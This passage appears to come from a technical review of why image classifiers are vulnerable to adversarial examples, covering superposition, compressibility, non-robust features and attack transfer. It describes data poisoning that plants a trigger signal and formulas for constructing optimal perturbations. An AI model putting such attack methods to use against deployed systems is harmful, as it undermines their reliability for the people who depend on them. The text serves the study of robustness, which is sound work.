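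They also created vulnerabilities by poisoning the training data. On CIFAR-10, poisoning as little as 0.1% of the images (50 out of 50,000) was enough to make modern networks learn, through ordinary training, to respond to a faint signal of the attacker's choice. This shows that unnecessary sensitivity to low-variance directions is enough to make a network vulnerable, and that a test set will not reveal this sensitivity. It does not show that networks trained on unpoisoned data become fragile in the same way.

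Low variance alone does not make a feature safe or dangerous, because its effect also depends on whether the feature helps separate the classes. Haldar and colleagues attribute vulnerability to learning too little from low-variance features that do. A beak, for example, varies little among birds or among insects but differs greatly between the two classes, so a large weight on it widens the margin. Tanay and colleagues instead added sensitivity in directions that did not help separate the classes, where any weight only helps the attacker.

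Barsbey, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness* that compressibility can create a small number of highly sensitive directions that an attacker can exploit. A network is compressible if a few units, or a few directions in its weight matrices, account for most of the magnitude of its weights. For example, a layer that stretches signals by a factor of 1 in each of 100 directions would stretch them by a factor of 10 in one direction if it concentrated the same total squared weight there.

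The analysis applies whether compression comes from an explicit penalty, the architecture or training itself. Feature averaging is an extreme case, since a network that has learned only two averages relies on two directions however many units it has. In Min and Vidal's odd-and-even task, the polynomial networks were more robust than the ReLU network and spread their hidden signals over more directions. Barsbey and colleagues report that the effect of compressibility on robustness persists under adversarial training. Robustness also depends on the overall scale of the weights, so a compressible network with small weights can be more robust than a less compressible one with large weights.

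## Small models whose internal features are known

Allen-Zhu and Li's networks became fragile even though the patterns in their data were perpendicular to one another. Another hypothesis attributes fragility to layers having too few dimensions. In this research, a feature is a property of the input that a network represents as a direction in a layer's activations (the signals that the layer's units send on). If the network has more features to represent than a layer has dimensions, the directions must overlap. Researchers call this superposition. It causes interference, an unwanted change in the read-out of one feature when an overlapping feature is active.

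Elhage and colleagues set out the hypothesis in 2022 and suggested that attackers could exploit interference, though they hesitated to say how much of practical networks' vulnerability it explains. Nobody has a full list of the features in an image classifier, so researchers can't count them or measure the angles between them. Most of the evidence therefore comes from small models whose features the researchers chose themselves.

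### Three features in a plane

Suppose that a layer has two dimensions and stores three features as arrows of length 1. Feature 1 points at 0°, feature 2 at 120°, and feature 3 halfway between them at 60°. The layer's activation is the sum of the arrows, each multiplied by the strength a of its feature. To read a feature back, the network projects this sum onto the feature's arrow. Arrows 60° apart have an overlap of 0.5 and arrows 120° apart have an overlap of −0.5, so the read-outs are

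feature 1: a₁ − 0.5a₂ + 0.5a₃

feature 2: −0.5a₁ + a₂ + 0.5a₃

feature 3: 0.5a₁ + 0.5a₂ + a₃

An input contains only feature 1, at a strength of 0.5. An attacker lowers feature 1 by 0.1, raises feature 2 by 0.25, and leaves feature 3 unchanged.

| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True strength before the attack | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Read-out before | 0.5 | −0.25 | 0.25 |
| True strength after the attack | 0.4 | 0.25 | 0 |
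| Read-out after | 0.275 | 0.05 | 0.325 |

Feature 1 is still the strongest feature in the input, but feature 3 now has the largest read-out even though it is absent from the input. With three dimensions and perpendicular arrows, each read-out would equal its feature's true strength, and the attack would fail.

This arrangement can persist under ordinary training if the features are sparse, meaning each is absent from most inputs. When only one feature is present, its read-out is the largest. The network can also subtract a constant from each read-out and set negative results to zero. Subtracting 0.25 would remove the false signal for feature 3 before the attack, but not after it. Combinations of features that hardly ever occur together add little to the training loss, so training does little to prevent the errors they cause.

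Wilkinson and Anley's unfinished draft, *A Preliminary Investigation Into Interpretable Adversarial Attacks Through Feature Interference in Superposition*, describes a digit classifier in which interference between features learned from real images produces a predictable error. One branch classifies MNIST digits from up to 128 learned features. The other compresses the same features into two dimensions and expands them again before classifying. The branches have similar accuracy on ordinary digits, 95.8% and 94.3% respectively. In the two-dimensional layer, the directions for 5 lie between those for 3 and those for 0. A hand-drawn figure that combines a 3 with a 0 activates no features for 5, yet the compressed branch labels it 5, while the other branch leans towards 3. The change to the figure is easy to see, and Wilkinson and Anley do not claim to explain ordinary adversarial perturbations.

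### Varying superposition through sparsity

Elhage and colleagues tested the idea in a model that compresses a list of features and tries to rebuild it. As superposition formed, vulnerability to perturbations a tenth as long as the average input rose more than threefold. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, extended this work with 100 features and 20 hidden units:

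h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each column of W is the direction of one feature. The network learns to make x′ as close as possible to x, but it cannot do this perfectly with 20 hidden units. The number of features it represents depends on their sparsity. If features are usually present, interference between them causes a lot of error, and the network represents only some of them. It can represent many more if they are usually absent. Changing the sparsity of the data therefore changes the amount of superposition without changing the size of the network. Gorton and Lewis measured superposition as features per dimension, the sum of the squared entries of W divided by the number of hidden units. The sum roughly counts the represented features, because a represented feature has a column of length about 1 and an ignored one has a column of length about 0.

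They trained 30 models, varying how often each feature was present from always to a tenth of the time. Their main attack added a little noise to an input and then took one gradient step, with the same ℓ2 budget of a tenth of the average input norm. Vulnerability rose with superposition. With a second attack, calculated directly from the weights, the correlation between features per dimension and vulnerability was about 0.99.

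Part of this correlation follows from the arithmetic of the model. Leaving the ReLU aside, a perturbation of length ε can change the read-out of a feature with direction v by at most ε‖Wᵀv‖. If n directions of length 1 are spread evenly over m dimensions, this equals

ε√(n/m)

If features do not overlap, the largest change is ε. Packing 100 features into 20 dimensions raises it by a factor of √5, or about 2.2. This interference is a modest weakness, since amplifying a perturbation tenfold would take 100 features per dimension. Gorton and Lewis argue that errors build up from layer to layer in a deep network, which could make the total effect much larger, but a model with a single compressed layer cannot show whether this happens.

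Under the gradient attack, vulnerability dipped sharply where the features formed antipodal pairs, in which two features point in opposite directions along one dimension. Gorton and Lewis do not explain the dip. A likely reason is that each feature in such a pair interferes only with its partner, and always negatively. Raising one feature pushes the read-out of the other below zero, where the ReLU sets it to zero, so the attacker cannot create a false signal. The attack may also have been weaker there, because a single-step attack has little gradient to use when most ReLUs output zero, and the added noise may not have fully solved that problem. If the dip is real, vulnerability depends on how the features are arranged as well as on the number of features per dimension.

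Sparsity is an imperfect way to vary superposition, because models with different amounts of superposition are then tested on different inputs. Gorton and Lewis expect this to hide some of superposition's effect, since sparser inputs leave fewer ReLUs open to attack. Greater sparsity also leads the network to represent more features, which gives an attacker more to manipulate. To separate the effect of overlap from that of the number of features, an experiment would have to keep the features fixed and change only the space available for them.

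### Adversarial training and the number of features

Gorton and Lewis also tested whether adversarial training reduces superposition. They trained models with the same range of sparsity on an equal mixture of clean and adversarial inputs. At a given sparsity, the adversarially trained model was less vulnerable and had fewer features per dimension than the standard one. In the pair they examined most closely, adversarial training roughly halved the average overlap between different features. But the adversarially trained models were often more robust than their remaining superposition would predict, so reduced superposition cannot fully explain their robustness.

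*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) repeated the comparison at four sparsity levels and found that the adversarially trained models stopped representing some features. To learn which ones, Elimadi built a dataset with 30 strong features, multiplied by 6, and 70 weak ones, multiplied by 0.2. The weak features represent non-robust features, which are predictive but fragile. The adversarially trained model dropped exactly the 70 weak features at every sparsity level, while the standard model dropped none at the two highest levels.

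The clean split depends heavily on the chosen numbers. When each feature is present a tenth of the time, an average input has a length of about 9, so the attack budget is about 0.9. A weak feature never exceeds 0.2, so the budget is several times what an attacker needs to erase or fake it, and a model loses almost nothing by ignoring it. Elimadi also picked the four sparsity levels because adversarial training consistently removed more features there than standard training did. The experiment shows one way adversarial training can reduce superposition, but it doesn't show that overlap made the weak features fragile, because they would have been just as easy to erase in a network with a separate dimension for each.

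In real networks, Gorton and Lewis could vary robustness but not superposition. They used four ResNet18 models that other researchers had trained on ImageNet, one normally and three adversarially with ℓ2 budgets of 1, 3 and 5. The measure from the small model does not work for these networks, because doubling one layer's weights and biases and halving the next layer's weights leaves a ReLU classifier's outputs unchanged but quadruples the earlier layer's sum of squared weights.

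Gorton and Lewis used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns a large dictionary of directions and rebuilds each of a layer's activations from a few of them. They allowed it 8, 16 or 32 directions at a time and used its reconstruction error as a proxy for superposition. They reasoned that superposition should raise the error because it gives a layer more features to learn, more of them active at once, and more confusion between them. More robust networks had a lower error at each setting. Gorton and Lewis could not think of any change to the network that would lower the error without reducing superposition.

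But the error can change while superposition stays the same. Suppose a layer has 50 features, each with its own perpendicular direction, and all 50 are active on every image. The layer has no superposition, but an autoencoder limited to eight directions will reconstruct its activations poorly. If adversarial training left only eight of those features, the error would fall to almost nothing, and superposition would still be zero. Adversarial training may well simplify activations in this way by teaching a network to ignore fine detail. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, likewise concludes that untested confounds limit what the proxy can show about feature count and interference.

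The autoencoders also showed that, in the last stage of ResNet18, about 126 dictionary features were active on a clean image and about 351 after a PGD attack. Gorton and Lewis expected an increase, since an attacker who exploits interference has to activate many features slightly. However, the one-step attack FGSM raised the number only to 128. FGSM is weaker than PGD, but it fools ordinary networks often enough to suggest that an attack can succeed without activating many extra features in the last stage. The increase under PGD might also have occurred because an autoencoder trained on clean activations uses more of its dictionary for any unusual input.

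Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, measured superposition differently and obtained a less uniform result. They computed each dictionary feature's share pᵢ of the total activation and then an effective number of features:

F = exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ)

If 100 features have equal shares, F is 100. If a few features account for nearly everything, F is close to the number of those features. Dividing F by the number of neurons gives the measure of superposition. In small models with known features, this measure correlated at 0.94 with the value computed directly from the weights.

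Adversarial training raised the measured number of features to as much as twice its original value on two-class tasks, but lowered it by up to 60% on ten-class tasks. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the early layers lost up to half their features, while the late layers ended with up to four times as many. In a version a quarter as wide, the late layers did not gain features. Bereska and colleagues conclude that robust training adds features when a network has spare capacity and removes them when the task is hard for its size.

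This contradicts the prediction that robustness always requires less superposition. It does not necessarily contradict the ResNet18 result, because classifying ImageNet's 1,000 classes is hard for such a small network, and Bereska and colleagues would expect superposition to fall in that case. Their measure ignores the angles between features, so a network could represent more features and still reduce the harm from interference by arranging them better. The measure also depends on the autoencoder's settings, so they recommend using it only to compare networks measured in the same way.

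### Predicting an attack from the weights

In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) studied networks that classify inputs rather than rebuild them, and asked which perturbation an attacker should choose. In their synthetic task, an input is a list of numbers between 0 and 1, most of them zero. Each number is evidence for one class, and the correct label is the class with the most evidence in total. The researchers can therefore calculate the true label of an altered input exactly, which is impossible for photographs. An attack counts as successful only if it changes the network's answer without changing the true label.

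The network has two linear layers:

h = Wₑx

z = W_d h

The first compresses the input into a bottleneck h with fewer dimensions than there are classes. The second computes one logit per class, and its row w_c is the direction along which the network reads the evidence for class c. To turn an input of class j into class k, an attacker has to raise the difference

z_k − z_j = (w_k − w_j) · Wₑx

Adding a perturbation δ to x changes this difference by

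(w_k − w_j) · Wₑδ = δ · Wₑᵀ(w_k − w_j)

For a fixed length of δ, the product is largest when the two vectors are parallel, so the best ℓ2 perturbation is

δ ∝ Wₑᵀ(w_k − w_j)

If vᵢ is the direction in which the first layer writes the evidence for class i, the attack changes that evidence in proportion to vᵢ · (w_k − w_j). When all the directions are perpendicular, this product is zero for every class except j and k. When they overlap, changing the evidence for other classes also helps the attack. In the plane with three features, suppose that each feature is the evidence for one class and that the network writes and reads it along the same direction. The best attack from class 1 to class 3 then changes the evidence for classes 1, 2 and 3 in the proportions −0.5, 1 and 0.5. The largest change is in the evidence for class 2, which is neither the original class nor the target.

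Stevinson and colleagues measured the cosine between this prediction and perturbations found by PGD, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means perpendicular ones. The average was 0.97 for six classes in two dimensions, 0.96 for 30 classes in ten dimensions, and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions, compared with about 0 for random directions. Adding a ReLU to the output hardly changed the results.

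The match between PGD and the formula does not by itself establish superposition as the source of the vulnerability, as *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* also notes. In a linear network, Wₑᵀ(w_k − w_j) is the gradient of z_k − z_j with respect to the input, and PGD follows gradients, so the two would agree with or without superposition. An independent replication in 2026 confirmed that PGD matched the formula even when the directions were perpendicular, although the attacks failed in that case.

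The stronger evidence comes from removing the compression. When the bottleneck had as many dimensions as there were classes, the network learned perpendicular directions, and Stevinson and colleagues found no successful attack in 1,000 attempts at any budget they tried. They then fixed the bottleneck's width and increased the number of classes. The table gives robust accuracy at an ℓ2 budget of 0.2 for both the original experiment and the replication.

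| Classes per dimension | Two dimensions, original | Two dimensions, replication | Five dimensions, original | Five dimensions, replication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.7% | 100% | 92.0% | 97.3% |
| 2 | 75.8% | 79.5% | 87.2% | 70.5% |
| 3 | 31.0% | 50.4% | 59.0% | 50.6% |
| 4 | 11.1% | 18.7% | 33.5% | 30.1% |

Adding classes also makes the task harder, which could lower robust accuracy even without superposition. But in the table, robust accuracy was 11.1% with eight classes in two dimensions and 87.2% with ten classes in five dimensions. The replication found 18.7% and 70.5%. The network with more classes was far more robust, so the shortage of dimensions must account for much of the difference. This comparison separates the effect of overlap from that of the number of features, which varying sparsity could not do.

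The 92.0% robust accuracy for five classes in five dimensions seems inconsistent with the 1,000 failed attacks. The two results may measure different things, since robust accuracy can also count as errors inputs that the network got wrong before the attack or perturbations that changed the true label. The original attack also appears to have been weaker than described. Researchers replicating the work found that the released code lacked the random starting points and restarts mentioned in the paper. They added these, used larger steps and trained for 20,000 steps instead of 5,000. Their numbers differ from the originals by up to 19 percentage points, but robustness falls in the same order in both.

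The case without compression also calls for caution, because a network with perpendicular directions can add up the evidence and compare the totals exactly as the labelling rule does. It has no adversarial examples because it makes no errors at all. The experiment proves that compression is sufficient to create adversarial examples in a task that is otherwise perfectly solvable. Image classifiers have no exact rule to apply, and extra dimensions would not make them label every possible picture correctly.

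### Why attacks transfer between compressed models

The same formula gives an account of transfer. Suppose that a second network has the same arrangement of directions as the first, but rotated by a matrix Q. Its best perturbation is

(QWₑ)ᵀ(Qw_k − Qw_j) = WₑᵀQᵀQ(w_k − w_j) = Wₑᵀ(w_k − w_j)

because QᵀQ is the identity for a rotation. The two networks may have entirely different weights, but the same perturbation is best against both.

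Independently trained networks will arrange their features in the same way if the data favour one arrangement. Stevinson and colleagues proposed that training keeps features apart when they often occur together, because interference between those features does the most harm. Under each of three conditions, they trained ten networks with different random starting weights and tested whether attacks transferred between all 45 pairs. When classes occurred independently, the arrangements differed from network to network and 5% of attacks transferred. When classes occurred in pairs, 33% did. When the classes formed a ring in which neighbours tended to be active together, the networks learned nearly identical arrangements and 98% of attacks transferred.

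The replication found the same trend with different percentages. It also found that classes that occur together do not always move apart. With enough dimensions they stayed nearly perpendicular, but in a tight bottleneck they tilted towards each other until each pair pointed in almost the same direction. Both outcomes depend on the data, not the random starting weights, so either can make networks alike.

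However, changing the correlations changes more than the arrangement. In the ring, several neighbouring classes are often active at once, so the top two scores may be closer and their order easier to reverse in any network, which could by itself raise the transfer rate. Frei and colleagues' theorem offers another explanation that does not require a shortage of dimensions. It shows that a single perturbation built from the cluster centres fools every network that training can converge to. In both accounts, the data shape what independently trained networks learn and so make them vulnerable to the same perturbations.

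### Vision transformers with a bottleneck

To test the account on images, Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers, which divide a picture into patches and exchange information between them. They inserted a bottleneck just before the final layer, or head, which computes the class logits. The head is convenient to study because each row of its weight matrix is the direction for a known class. The features in the rest of the network remain unknown.

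For each successful attack from a source class s to a target class t, they computed the correlation between two lists of per-class values. The first list contains how far the perturbation pushes each class's logit, estimated from the gradient at the original image. The second contains the overlap of each class direction with w_t − w_s, calculated from the head's weights alone. They left out the source and target classes, which would agree by construction. An attack that turned a truck into a car, for example, also raised the logit for ship and lowered the one for horse, as the head's geometry predicted.

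The table shows the CIFAR-10 results at a budget of 2/255. Overlap is the average absolute cosine between two class directions.

| Bottleneck dimensions | Clean accuracy | Overlap | Correlation between head and attack | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 58.7% | 0.61 | 0.89 | 11.5% |
| 3 | 79.0% | 0.43 | 0.81 | 12.9% |
| 5 | 87.4% | 0.23 | 0.59 | 13.4% |
| 10 | 89.3% | 0.12 | 0.16 | 13.8% |

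The correlation also rose as the bottleneck narrowed on three other image datasets. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, it went from 0.34 at 100 dimensions to 0.61 at 20.

A two-dimensional bottleneck would by itself produce a fairly high correlation, because all ten logits depend on two numbers, and any attack that raises the target class's logit relative to the source class's must push those numbers roughly along w_t − w_s. If the class directions were evenly spaced around a circle and the push were otherwise random, the average correlation would be about 0.64. The measured correlation of 0.89 is well above that, so the head's geometry does predict the attack, but much of the correlation comes from the bottleneck.

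The low clean accuracy of the transformer with a two-dimensional bottleneck (58.7%) does not explain the correlation. A ResNet-50 with the same bottleneck kept 94.5% clean accuracy and still had a correlation of 0.80, compared with 0.33 at ten dimensions.

A more serious limitation is that the correlation describes the form of successful attacks, not how often attacks succeed. Relieving superposition in the head did not make these networks harder to fool. Widening the bottleneck from two dimensions to ten cut the overlap between class directions to a fifth of its original value, but accuracy under attack rose by only 2.3 percentage points. Clean accuracy in the runs used for this test rose from 57.6% to 89.1%. Of the images that each network classified correctly before the attack, about 20% were still classified correctly after it with the tightest bottleneck, and about 15% with the widest.

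Stevinson and colleagues use the same figures to argue against a different explanation, that compressed networks are fragile merely because they have less capacity. Accuracy on blurred and noisy images rose with clean accuracy, from 50.2% to 77.2%, while accuracy under attack stayed low. That supports the view that adversarial vulnerability is not general weakness. But it also suggests that something other than crowding in the head makes the widest network vulnerable. The cause could be superposition in earlier layers or mechanisms unrelated to superposition. A budget of 2/255 leaves so few images correct that a difference in the smallest adversarial perturbations might not show up, and attacks at smaller budgets would test this.

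### Weight decay as a hidden bottleneck

Few practical networks have a two-dimensional layer before the head, so Stevinson and colleagues looked for a similar effect without one. They trained transformers with 384 dimensions before the head on CIFAR-10 and increased the weight decay. As weight decay rose from 0.1 to 2.0, the number of directions needed to capture 95% of the activations' variance fell from 29 to 6, so even a network with wide layers can be short of usable dimensions. Over the same range, the correlation between head and attack rose from 0.14 to 0.79.

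They conclude from this that standard regularisation may inadvertently create adversarial vulnerability. The experiment supports only a narrower claim about the form of the attacks, because it again did not measure their success. Szegedy and colleagues, by contrast, found that stronger weight decay increased the size of the smallest perturbations that fooled a linear classifier, and Galloway and colleagues found that it stopped vulnerability from growing with image size. Weight decay could well crowd the class directions together while also making the network less sensitive to its input overall.

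The pattern also depends on how hard the classes are to tell apart. Stevinson and colleagues fine-tuned a transformer on CIFAR-10 after it had been pretrained on 14 million images, and its accuracy was close to 100%. When this model had a bottleneck, its class directions were evenly spaced, and their order varied randomly between training runs. They suggest that networks trained only on CIFAR-10 share an arrangement because they confuse the same pairs of classes. A network that confuses almost no classes lacks this shared arrangement in its head, so the rotation argument cannot use the head alone to explain transfer between strong classifiers.

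Stevinson and colleagues claim that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability, but not that it is necessary, and they expect it to matter most in networks with limited capacity. Gorton and Lewis go further and take seriously the possibility that superposition is the primary cause.

### Narrow and wide networks

An early objection to that stronger claim rests on a 2022 report by Huang and colleagues that deep, narrow networks are harder to fool than shallow, wide ones with the same number of parameters and similar accuracy. If narrow layers force more superposition, and superposition causes vulnerability, the deep, narrow networks should be easier to fool.

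Defenders of the hypothesis reply that a narrow network does not necessarily have more superposition. If two networks learn the same features and have the same total number of neurons, the deeper one can spread its features over more layers, so the average superposition may be equal. A counterargument is that each layer still has to pass on whatever the later layers need, and a narrow layer must pack that information more densely. Both arguments are about quantities that nobody measured in those networks.

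The comparison also changes depth, which affects a network in many ways besides the space in each layer. It is therefore good evidence that width does not dominate robustness, but only weak evidence about superposition itself. The transformers with an added bottleneck offer a closer test because only the width of one layer changed. The narrower networks were still not clearly easier to fool. In the synthetic task, however, crowding greatly reduced robustness. With the hidden layer fixed at two dimensions, going from two classes to eight cut robust accuracy from 98.7% to 11.1%.

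There is even less direct evidence for language models. Wilkinson and Anley measured the overlap between features in the dictionary of a sparse autoencoder trained on Gemma 2, a Google language model. On average, a feature's highest cosine similarity with any other feature was 0.49, and its 27th highest was 0.25. Four features that each have a similarity of 0.25 with a fifth could together imitate it at full strength. Some of the overlap probably reflects related meanings rather than a lack of space, and Wilkinson and Anley did not build an attack on the model. They also doubt that an attacker could easily bring the required features together at one point in a text, because the model's attention mechanism determines which information is combined.

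## Experiments that change the training data

Researchers can't list the features in a collection of photographs, as Stevinson and colleagues could for their synthetic inputs, but they can change the photographs or their labels while keeping the architecture, loss and optimiser the same. They train a network on the altered data in the ordinary way, then measure its clean and robust accuracy on unaltered test images. If the network is much more or less fragile than usual, the data must be part of the reason. Tanay and colleagues had used poisoned images to show that altered data can give a network a new weakness. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued that ordinary image collections also make networks vulnerable.

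### Useful features that a small change can reverse

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, which is broader than a direction in a layer's activations. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if

average of y · f(x) > 0

It is robustly useful if the average stays above zero when an attacker makes the worst allowed change to every image:

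average of [ the minimum over allowed δ of y · f(x + δ) ] > 0

A non-robust feature is useful but not robustly useful. For example, in a task of telling cats from dogs, a faint fur texture might have an average y · f(x) of 0.5. If an attack can shift f by 2 in either direction, the average falls to −1.5, and the texture is then correlated with the wrong animal.

Ordinary training favors features that help predict the label, whether or not an attacker could reverse them. Ilyas and colleagues therefore expect networks to learn both robust and non-robust features, and attacks to work by reversing the non-robust ones. Attacks would then transfer between networks, because networks trained on similar images would learn similar non-robust features.

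### Images made with a robust network

If non-robust features cause the vulnerability, removing them from the training images should make an ordinarily trained network more robust. Nobody knows how to find them in the pixels, so Ilyas and colleagues used an adversarially trained ResNet-50 as a filter. For each CIFAR-10 training image x, they took a different training image at random and adjusted its pixels for 1,000 steps to solve

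minimise over x′ the value of ‖g(x′) − g(x)‖₂

where g gives the activations just before the network's final layer. The finished image x′ received the label of x. It contains the features of x that the robust network uses, while the features left over from the random starting image have no relation to the label. Ilyas and colleagues then trained a new network on these images without any adversarial examples. As a control, they made a second dataset in the same way with a standard-trained network as the filter.

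| Training data | Training method | Clean accuracy | Accuracy at ℓ2 0.25 | Accuracy at ℓ2 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images | Standard | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Images made with the standard network | Standard | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |
| Images made with the robust network | Standard | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Ordinary images | Adversarial | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |

The control had almost no robustness, so the procedure for making the images does not itself produce robustness. Accuracy at the smaller budget was still about 48% under up to 2,500 steps of PGD and under another attack with a different loss. The results also held when the new network had a different architecture from the filter, so the images did not merely encode one network's weights.

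In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) use the robust dataset as a counterexample to any claim that batch normalisation, SGD or a similar ingredient makes a network vulnerable whatever the data. The dataset is a good counterexample to the claim that standard training always produces networks as fragile as usual. However, the robustness came from an adversarially trained network, which had already selected the features. The experiment transfers that robustness to a set of images but does not show how to get it by standard training on ordinary photographs.

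Networks trained on robust images also lack much of the adversarially trained network's robustness. Crawford and colleagues repeated the experiment with ℓ∞ attacks. Their network trained on robust images kept 42.2% accuracy at 3/255, where the ordinary network had almost none. At 8/255 it kept only 2.0%, while the adversarially trained network kept most of its accuracy. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, found that a network trained on such a dataset had 14.35% accuracy under PGD at 4/255 and 12.37% under AutoAttack. Part of the loss may occur because the robust images look unusual. Ilyas and colleagues' network had 62.49% robust accuracy on test images processed in the same way as its training images, but 48.27% on ordinary test images.

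### Wrong labels that teach the right classes

In their other experiment, Ilyas and colleagues left the images almost unchanged and gave them new labels. They chose a target class for each CIFAR-10 training image and ran 100 steps of PGD, with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, to make a standard network classify the image as that class. That budget allows a change of about 2.3/255 per pixel value if it is spread evenly over the image. They then labelled the perturbed images with their target classes, trained a new network on them, and tested it on clean images with their correct labels.

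One version of the dataset chose the targets at random. The other always used the next class in the list, so every cat became a slightly altered cat labelled "deer". Every label in this fixed-shift dataset would look wrong to a person. A network that learned from the visible animal would classify unaltered cats as deer and score close to zero.

| Labels in training | Test accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Test accuracy on nine animal classes from ImageNet |
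|---|---|---|
| Correct | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Random target | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Fixed shift | 43.7% | 64.4% |

On CIFAR-10, the network trained on the fixed shift gave the correct class for 43.7% of clean images and the shifted class for only 16.2%. It had learned to recognize deer, for example, from altered images of cats. When Ilyas and colleagues used an adversarially trained network to make the perturbations, the figures were 5.8% and 65.5%. The perturbations from the standard network must therefore contain patterns that also occur in clean images and predict their labels. Overfitting to the CIFAR-10 test set is an unlikely explanation, since the fixed-shift network also scored 44% on CIFAR-10.1, a newer set of test images.

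Ilyas and colleagues also linked these patterns to transfer. They trained five architectures on fixed-shift data made with a ResNet-50. The architectures that learned more from these data were also fooled more often by the ResNet-50's adversarial examples after ordinary training. This trend is consistent with transfer depending on shared non-robust features, though five architectures is a small sample.

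### Leaked cues and copied networks

Robust features may explain part of the random-target result. For example, a robust feature might equal 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and an attack might be able to shift it by 0.1. Random labels make the feature's original value useless, but every attack pushes it slightly towards the new label, and a new network can learn from that consistent shift. Goh (2019) tested this in *Robust Feature Leakage*, using ten features from a robust linear classifier. A linear model trained only on those features reached 23.5% test accuracy from the random-target data, so at least part of the 63.3% may not depend on non-robust features. From the fixed-shift data it reached only 6.81%, which is below chance. In that data, the feature is still at least 0.9 on cat images labelled "dog", because the attack is far too weak to reverse its sign.

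The fixed shift also avoids a flaw in the definition of non-robust features. Goh (2019) points out in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* that the sum of a robust, useful feature and a fragile, useless one counts as non-robust. Suppose that the useful part equals the label and the useless part averages zero but can shift by 5 under attack. The average of y · f(x) is 1 before an attack and −4 or lower after it, even though the attack barely changes the part that predicts the label. If all non-robust features were like this, a network trained on the fixed-shift data would link the useful part to the wrong class and fail on clean images. The network did not fail, so the patterns that the attack reverses must themselves be predictive.

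A different objection is that a network can learn from wrong labels even when the images are unperturbed. In *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, Wallace (2019) trained a ResNet-18 for only two epochs, relabelled the CIFAR-10 training images with its predictions, and kept only the 18,768 images it had mislabelled. A new network trained on these unaltered images and their wrong labels reached 49.7% accuracy on the test set. In another trial, a digit classifier labelled pictures of clothing as digits, and a new network trained on those pictures recognised 91% of real digits. Wallace concluded that these results and those of Ilyas and colleagues are forms of distillation, in which one network learns from another's outputs.

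Engstrom and colleagues accept this description but reply that a network can pass on useful features only if it has them. For example, the first ResNet-18 might have learned to associate green backgrounds with frogs and therefore labelled a horse on grass "frog". The new network then learns the same association, which often holds in the test set. This explains Wallace's result well, but it doesn't explain the fixed-shift result, where the new label depends on the image's original class and not on any resemblance in the picture. There, the altered cat images could carry information about deer only through the perturbation. Networks might still store and share such information through interference between overlapping features that many networks arrange in similar ways.

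### Fragile features and accuracy

Useful non-robust features occur in medical images as well as everyday photographs. Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) repeated the mislabelled-data experiment on five medical datasets, at an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255, in *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*. On tissue slides with nine classes, a network trained on the mislabelled data reached 59.24% balanced accuracy, compared with 11% for guessing. On chest X-rays with two classes, it reached 81.62%, compared with 50%. They chose the target classes at random, so the tissue figure may include some leakage from robust features.

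Mouton and colleagues also used adversarial training to discourage the use of non-robust features. Balanced accuracy fell from 88.55% to 76.08% on uncorrupted tissue slides, but rose from 24.89% to 45.78% on blurred, noisy or otherwise corrupted ones. Non-robust features seem to help on images like those in training and to fail when image quality changes. Adversarial training changes more than the choice of features, so this comparison isolates their effect less directly than the one with altered labels.

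Fragile cues might also cause errors on clean images. *Natural Jammers* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared a standard ResNet-50 with a robust (adversarially trained) one on 50,000 ImageNet photographs. Only the robust network was right on 4.28% of them, and only the standard network was right on 10.00%. When fine detail was removed from the images that only the robust network had classified correctly, the standard network got 31.8% of them right. Zhang and colleagues attribute its original errors to fine detail that conflicts with the visible object. But any two networks disagree on some images, and because the standard network had misclassified every image in this group, almost any change to them would correct some errors. A comparison with a second standard network would show how much of the recovery is due to fragile cues.

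### Adversarial examples that teach nothing

The fixed-shift experiment shows that PGD perturbations contain useful features, but an attack might succeed without them. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, built perturbations that fool one ResNet18 and leave other networks unaffected. If f is the attacked network and f₁ to f₁₀ are ten others trained from different random weights, the attack minimises

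L(f, x, target class) + average over i of L(fᵢ, x, true class)

The first term pushes f towards the wrong class, while the second keeps the other ten networks on the correct class. At an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, this attack fooled f about as often as PGD (98.6% versus 99.6%), but only 0.8% of its perturbations transferred to a newly trained ResNet18, compared with 52.1% for PGD.

Nakkiran then repeated the fixed-shift experiment with both attacks. The table gives the shares of clean test images that the new network assigned to the correct class and to the shifted class.

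| Perturbations in the training data | Correct class | Shifted class |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Non-transferring attack, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| PGD, ℓ2 2.5 | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Non-transferring attack, ℓ2 2.5 | 2.8% | 70.8% |

With the non-transferring perturbations, the new network learned from the visible objects and learned almost nothing about the target classes. Some adversarial examples therefore contain no useful feature of the target class that a new network can learn. They are bugs in one network that depend on how its training happened to turn out. The second term in the attack also rewards evidence for the true class, which may have strengthened the link between the original object and the shifted label. The low share of correct answers may therefore slightly exaggerate the perturbations' lack of useful features.

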